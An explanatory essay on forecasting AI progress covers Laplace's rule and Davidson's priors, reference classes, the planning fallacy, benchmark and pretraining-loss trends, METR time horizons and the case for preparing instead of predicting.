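Experts have usually forecast AI progress better than superforecasters. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave the four AI results an average probability of 24.6 percent, compared with 9.7 percent for superforecasters. Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical participant in either group did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably but did not clearly beat that rule.

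Superforecasters have since changed their minds more than experts have. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

People can also learn from a bad forecast. After the surprise of 2022, Steinhardt published his own one-year forecasts for MATH and MMLU. The results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his predictions, close to the middle. Todd says he had corrected his mistakes about trends and S-shaped curves by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been more accurate since.

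A good record of forecasting benchmarks may not carry over to other subjects. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) looks back at *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story Kokotajlo published in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and then agents. His predictions about politics and culture mostly failed. Nardo argues that politics, economics and culture will increasingly determine what happens with AI, and that the people who foresaw its technical progress have no comparable record in those areas.

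## How should past failures change a forecast made today?

By the end of 2026, AI forecasts had failed in two ways. The dates that people named for human-level AI passed without it, and the test scores that people had predicted since 2021 were mostly too low. How the missed dates should change a forecast depends on whether each year of waiting brings success closer. A year without a win doesn't change a lottery player's chances the next year, but a year of work brings a half-built house closer to completion.

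### Three models of waiting

In a lottery, every year has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. If that chance is 13 percent, the chance of going five years without success is

0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50,

so the median wait is about five years. If five years pass and nothing happens, the median wait is still five years. Somebody who believed this about AI could have said "five years away" in 2010, 2015 and 2020 without contradicting herself.

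She could reasonably keep the same forecast distance for a decade or two, but not from 1956 until now. If the yearly chance of success were 13 percent, the chance of 20 years without success would be about 6 percent, and the chance of 70 years without it about 1 in 17,000. Well before 70 years had passed, she should have suspected that the yearly chance was lower than she thought.

The house is different because the amount of work is fixed. If 20 years of work remain today, 19 should remain next year. A forecaster who believes this and still says "20 years" a decade later has misjudged either the amount of work or how fast people are doing it.

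In the third model, each year again has a constant chance of success, but nobody knows what it is and people have to learn it from the failures. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases. He started by treating every possible chance from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After n failures, the chance that the next year also fails is then (n + 1)/(n + 2). To get the chance that the next m years all fail, multiply the yearly chances together:

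(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

Most of the terms cancel, so after n years without success, the chance of at least one success in the next m years is m/(n + m + 1). About 70 years have passed since the Dartmouth workshop, so the chance of human-level AI within the next five years would be 5/76, or 6.6 percent. The median wait is always n + 1 years, which is now 71.

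| Model | Median wait now | Median wait after five more years without success |
|---|---|---|
| Constant chance of 13% a year | 5 years | 5 years |
| Fixed work, 20 years of it left | 20 years | 15 years |
| Laplace's rule, after 70 years | 71 years | 76 years |

Under Laplace's rule, the predicted date moves two years later for every year that passes. I. J. Good's predicted date moved at the same rate between 1962 and 1970, though nothing suggests that he used the rule. All three forecasters in the table have seen the same 70 years of failure, so no one can tell from the record alone which of them to imitate.

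### Replacing Laplace's starting assumption

Laplace's rule gives poor forecasts when there are no past failures to count. It starts with a 50 percent chance of success in the first year and 91 percent within ten, so somebody who used it in 1956 would have been more optimistic than Herbert Simon. The forecast also depends on how long each attempt is assumed to last. If attempts last two years instead of one, the chance of success in the first decade is 83 percent, and if they last a month, it is 99 percent.

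Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, kept Laplace's way of learning from failure but replaced the starting assumption. A prior is what somebody believes before looking at the evidence, and Davidson's priors are "semi-informative" because they use a little general knowledge about technology. Davidson defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/N, the simplest version of the method gives a chance of

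m/(N + n + m − 1)

for the next m years. With N = 2, this is Laplace's rule. Davidson preferred N = 300, which in 2021 gave a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

With N = 300, the chance of success in the first five years after 1956 was 1.6 percent. After 70 years of failure, the chance for the next five years is 1.3 percent, so the failures have hardly changed the forecast. Someone who initially expected AGI to take centuries would not be very surprised that it has not arrived, and so would learn little from its absence. Davidson concluded that a very low estimate has to come mainly from believing, before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

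The forecast then depends on N, which Davidson chose by looking at reference classes, or sets of past cases that resemble the new one. One class was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Another was inventions that transform work throughout society, which come less than once a century and so suggest a yearly chance below 1 percent. Davidson called all these arguments fairly weak and thought any N between 100 and 1,000 was reasonable.

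Calendar years may also be the wrong unit for counting attempts. A thousand researchers can try more ideas in a year than ten can, so Davidson also tried counting each 1 percent increase in all the research done so far as an attempt, or counting increases in the computing power used to train the largest systems. If total research grows by 10 percent in a year, that year contains about ten attempts. Both quantities were growing quickly, so these versions counted many attempts in the years before 2036.

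| What counts as an attempt | Low estimate for 2036 | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Growth in research work | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson's weighted average was 8 percent, with plausible values from 1 to 18.

The method is meant for someone who has been isolated since 1956 and has learned only how much research people were doing and that AGI had not arrived. She would not know what the best program of 2026 could do. Davidson admitted that this excludes the evidence many people consider most important. In 2021, that evidence was a reason to lower the near-term estimates, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. It is now a reason to raise them, but the method provides no way to work out by how much.

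### "They were wrong before, so they are wrong now"

People who tell the joke about AI are usually making a simpler argument than Davidson's:

1. People have often named dates for human-level AI.
2. Every date that has come due was wrong.
3. Today's forecasts are of the same kind.
4. So today's forecasts are probably wrong too.

The second step is less damning than it sounds. Until an event happens, every predicted date that has passed must be wrong, however good the forecasters were. In 1902, the year before the first powered flight, every predicted date for it that had passed was also wrong. The record of failed forecasts shows only that human-level AI has not arrived yet.

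The third step depends on the choice of reference class, and different choices lead to opposite advice.

| Reference class | Record | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Dates for human-level AI that have come due | all too early | a later date |
| Launch dates from heads of car companies | nearly all too early | a later date |
| Benchmark forecasts since 2021 | mostly too low | an earlier date |
| Davidson's 11 examples of ambitious technology that succeeded | median of 75 years to complete | about 2031, counting from 1956 |

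The last row is too encouraging because it lists only successes, leaving out projects that people gave up or are still working on. The other rows also have problems, because a forecast of when a company will sell something is not much like a forecast of when the whole field will achieve something, and a forecast of a test score is much narrower than either.

Another reason to doubt the third step is that AI has moved to learning systems, and forecasts about these do not depend on anyone writing the rules down. However, the people who promised driverless cars by 2020 were also relying on learning systems, so forecasts can still fail for other reasons.

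Open Philanthropy found that most arguments about long-range forecasting consist of anecdotes, with believers citing old forecasts that look prescient and skeptics citing embarrassing ones. It looked for a large, varied collection of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, with clear wording, stated probabilities and a simple baseline method for comparison, but could not find one. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", which might describe a chess computer.

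The existing evidence on long-range forecasts is mixed. The psychologist Philip Tetlock wrote that the accuracy of experts' political predictions declined toward chance five years out, but Open Philanthropy found a smaller decline than his description had led it to expect. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* cites later results in which experts forecast slow-moving features of world politics 25 years ahead. Their average squared error was 0.07, where 0 is perfect and always answering "50 percent" to a yes-or-no question would give 0.25. That is respectable, but the experts were forecasting things that rarely change, unlike AI.

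Sceptics have also been wrong. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews recalls attending a conference as a journalist in 2015 and deciding that the attendees were wasting their time on a technology that did not exist. He had assumed that if AI were so important, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be reacting to it, and he distrusted anything that sounded like futurism. He now calls his dismissal a clear mistake and says he takes the same people's stranger predictions seriously without necessarily believing them. One of his examples is a 2024 projection that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026, when it was on course for $650 to $700 billion.

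Matthews now works for a grant-maker that funds some of this community, and his examples are selected too. Sempere notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute failed to foresee the rise of language models, even though it had been worrying about advanced AI for longer than almost anyone. Forecasters can correctly expect a technology to matter without predicting what form it will take.

Past forecasts of AI have erred in both directions, which gives a forecaster more reason to widen her range than to move her median. Suppose her median is 2040 and she is 80 percent sure that AGI will arrive between 2032 and 2055. Moving the median and range ten years later would correct the 1960s mistake of predicting too early but worsen the 2025 mistake of predicting too late. Widening the range to between 2029 and 2080 allows for both. Armstrong and Sotala reached a similar conclusion in 2012,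 finding strong grounds for "dramatically increasing the uncertainty" in any AI timeline.

### Misjudging one's own project

People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, a bias that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy. They imagine the steps going as intended and pay too little attention to how long such projects usually take. In a 1994 study by the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, students expected on average to need 34 days to finish their theses and took 56. Only about 30 percent finished by the day they had predicted.

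Kahneman was once on a team writing a school textbook, and everyone on it expected to finish in about two years. He then asked a colleague, an expert on school curricula, how long similar teams had taken. The colleague said that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, though he too had guessed about two years a few minutes earlier. The team took eight years to finish. Kahneman called judging a project by the record of similar ones the "outside view".

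The planning fallacy plausibly explains why executives misjudged when their own companies' self-driving cars would be ready, and perhaps why Papert underestimated how hard computer vision would be when he planned his summer project. It does not explain why people forecast benchmark scores that were too low, since they were mostly predicting other people's work. Forecasters also can't correct an AGI forecast by checking how long earlier AGI projects took, because none has succeeded.

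People can also be too pessimistic about their own work. In 1901, after disappointing glider trials, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that man would not fly for fifty years. They flew in 1903. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the story in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argued that if the people about to succeed could not tell how close they were, other people's impression that a technology is decades away is very weak evidence.

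The title refers to a 1960s experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where people were filling in forms. Of those who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets everyone know that everyone else knows about the fire, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He expected no equivalent signal for AGI. He thought experts would keep disagreeing and most people would wait for others to react first. Matthews did much the same in 2015 when he looked to banks and insurers.

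The Wright brothers are a single case, which Yudkowsky chose because it fits his argument, and other inventors of the period announced flying machines that never flew properly. His argument also applies equally well in any year. If there would be no alarm whether AGI was two years away or fifty, the absence of one doesn't help us judge which is true. Yudkowsky gave a good reason not to be reassured by the lack of agreement, but he didn't give a reason to expect AGI soon.

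### When is expert judgement worth having?

Armstrong and Sotala drew on psychological research into when experts judge well. Experts do better when the task is repeated, when they can divide it into parts and analyse it objectively, and above all when they quickly find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster has nearly all these advantages, and can see by tomorrow whether the rain she predicted today fell. Somebody who predicts human-level AI in 2045 is judging a machine that has never existed, and may not live to see the result. The only clear advantage Armstrong and Sotala could find for AI timelines was that people expect the forecasts to contain errors.

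These conditions depend more on the task than on the person, so the same expert can be worth listening to on one question but not on another. Forecasts of next year's benchmark scores can be checked within a year, and people like Jacob Steinhardt have used the results to improve. A forecaster can make a long-range question more like a short-range one by splitting it into parts and stating what she expects along the way. When experts do badly, a simple formula built from their own criteria often does better.

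Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind" from insight. Grind is progress through steady work and money, and people predict it fairly well. Video games often come out late, but rarely decades late. Their best example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, which averages the work of many thousands of engineers. Insight requires an idea that nobody has had yet. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve such a problem.

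They complained that many forecasters named the year in which computers would match the brain's processing power and expected AI to follow. This assumes that steady effort is enough to produce AI, but few of those forecasters explained why no new insight would be needed.

The distinction is less clear now than it was in 2012, because AI has since produced the missing idea for the Riemann hypothesis. If companies can get new ideas by running more computers for longer, future research may become more predictable, but nobody yet knows how far this extends beyond subjects where a machine can check the answer.

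### Extending a trend

The most popular way to forecast AI is to draw a line through past results and continue it. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, so the line can continue after models get full marks on a single test. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without such reasoning had improved by 6 points a year.

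Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to older results and checked which best predicted results held back from the fitting. It found strong evidence on three of four measures that progress had sped up. A forecaster who extended the earlier, slower trend for two years would have been 16 points too low. Forecasters could see the change in the data only after it had begun, so the data would not have helped them before September 2024.

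Armstrong and Sotala suggested a useful check for forecasts that extend a trend: imagine that history had gone slightly differently, and ask whether the trend would have survived. Moore's law passes fairly well, because it needed little more than a market economy and no great catastrophe. The faster trend in Epoch AI's index does worse, because it would presumably have started two years later if researchers had taken two more years to learn how to train reasoning models.

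It is also unclear what the line measures. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, nostalgebraist separated the index by company. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company took the lead after speeding up, so the combined line can make the industry seem to keep accelerating. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies made the same one-time improvement at different times. If so, progress should continue at the new pace. If AI is instead speeding up its own development, as many people believe, progress should keep accelerating. The data so far fit either explanation.

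### The fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a different kind of trend, in pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the word that comes next a probability p, the loss for that word is −ln(p). The average loss is 0.69 for a model that always gives the right word a 50 percent chance, and 0.51 for one that always gives it 60 percent. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that tracking this loss is key to understanding progress in AI, because most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict.

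*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models that OpenAI tested on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If the faster rate lasts, one year will reduce the loss by about as much as seven years did before.

The faster progress since the bend may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that it may come from a backlog of delayed improvements. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that appeared around the time of the bend as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Releasing such a backlog would speed up progress only temporarily. gw does not claim that this is certainly what happened, but thinks anyone who proposes a more exciting explanation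 should first show that this one fails. That is reasonable, since there are only a few models after the bend.

There are also doubts about the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits the test sample was small. The article, which calls an artefact unlikely, also points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. In that time models learned to reason and advanced faster than most forecasters expected, so anyone who watched only the loss would have thought OpenAI had made almost no progress.

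A forecaster who knew next year's loss exactly would still have to guess what the model could do, partly because loss doesn't show what reinforcement learning will add after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but not what reinforcement learning will add. Commenting on OpenAI's graph, Yudkowsky said that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

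METR's time horizon avoids this problem because it describes tasks, but it is difficult to extrapolate because equal steps on the graph do not always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

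The growth rate of AI time horizons seems more certain than the horizons themselves. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That factor is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months if horizons double every four months. It matters more to a forecast date whether the doubling continues and whether success on the tests means success at work. METR's staff found that maintainers of real software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in one popular benchmark.

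### Models with parts, and crowds

Some forecasters try to model the causes of progress instead of its results. They estimate how fast computing power will grow, how much AI will speed up research and how capable a system must be to replace a programmer, and then calculate a date. Kwa (2026), in METR's *Notes*, built a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model with eight parameters. In February 2026, it predicted that 99 percent of AI research and development would be automated by about 2032.

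With such a model, people can see where they disagree, which they can't do with a date alone. But the forecast depends on every guess that goes into the model. Daniel Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, which removed 1.6 doublings from the wait. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date about six months closer, and nobody can measure which threshold is right. The forecast also doesn't account for anything the model's builder left out, such as a war, a shortage of chips or a new training method.

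The third approach is to ask many people and combine their answers. This works well when their mistakes are independent, because some guess too high and others too low. It can't remove a mistake they all share, as happened with FrontierMath.

Sempere explains that a good record can mislead. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2 percent chance of happening each year. One forecaster says 2 percent every year and another says zero. There is a 67 percent chance that 20 years will pass without the catastrophe, and in that case the second forecaster will have the better score. An organiser who selects people for past accuracy will therefore tend to pick those who predict that little will change, and their records will look excellent until a catastrophe happens.

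A crowd's forecast also depends on who is in it. Sempere belongs to a forecasting group that expected more dramatic change from AI than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did, although the members of both groups had strong records. And a crowd can only weigh possibilities that somebody in it has thought of. If nobody imagines that predicting text will produce a program that writes software, averaging their probabilities will not account for that possibility.

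### Prepare instead of predicting?

Narayanan thinks people should stop trying to foresee breakthroughs. New technology spreads slowly, so there is usually time to react after it appears. Electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories. Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, and there was little reason to doubt the technology would work one day. Governments could have spent those years planning how to compensate drivers who would lose their jobs. Instead, he complains, people are only now paying attention to the cars and pushing for measures such as bans.

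One advantage of his advice is that a government with a good system for supporting unemployed workers does not need to know whether AI will replace drivers or accountants first. But the Waymo example also counts against his advice, because people had time to adapt and wasted it. Many of them had heard for years that driverless cars were about to arrive. Governments seldom spend money on a problem unless they expect it to happen, so even adaptation depends on a forecast that people believe.

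Some preparations also take longer than the warning might last. Hospitals need at least five years to train a radiologist, so they have to decide now how many they will want in the 2030s. Laws, power stations and research into controlling AI take years too. And some uses of AI can have effects before the technology spreads through the economy. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is ready, without rebuilding factories or persuading customers. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, the most important effects will begin inside a few companies, where Narayanan's 40 years do not apply.

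How certain a forecast must be depends on the decision. A 6.6 percent chance of human-level AI within five years would be a poor reason to abandon a medical career but ample reason for a government to pay for a contingency plan. People insure their houses against fires that are far less likely. Sempere complains that most AI forecasts are not connected to any decision, so readers argue about whether a date is right instead of asking whether it would change what they do.

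Another possibility is to tie the preparation to a measurement instead of a date. Pachocki proposes that AI companies agree on limits for loss and other measures, and that no company cross a limit until it is good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Nobody would have to predict when a model will reach a limit. In effect, the limits would be the fire alarm that Yudkowsky thought would never exist. But the companies would have to choose the right measures. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. Under a limit on loss alone, a company that was allowed to build GPT-4o could have gone on to build o3.
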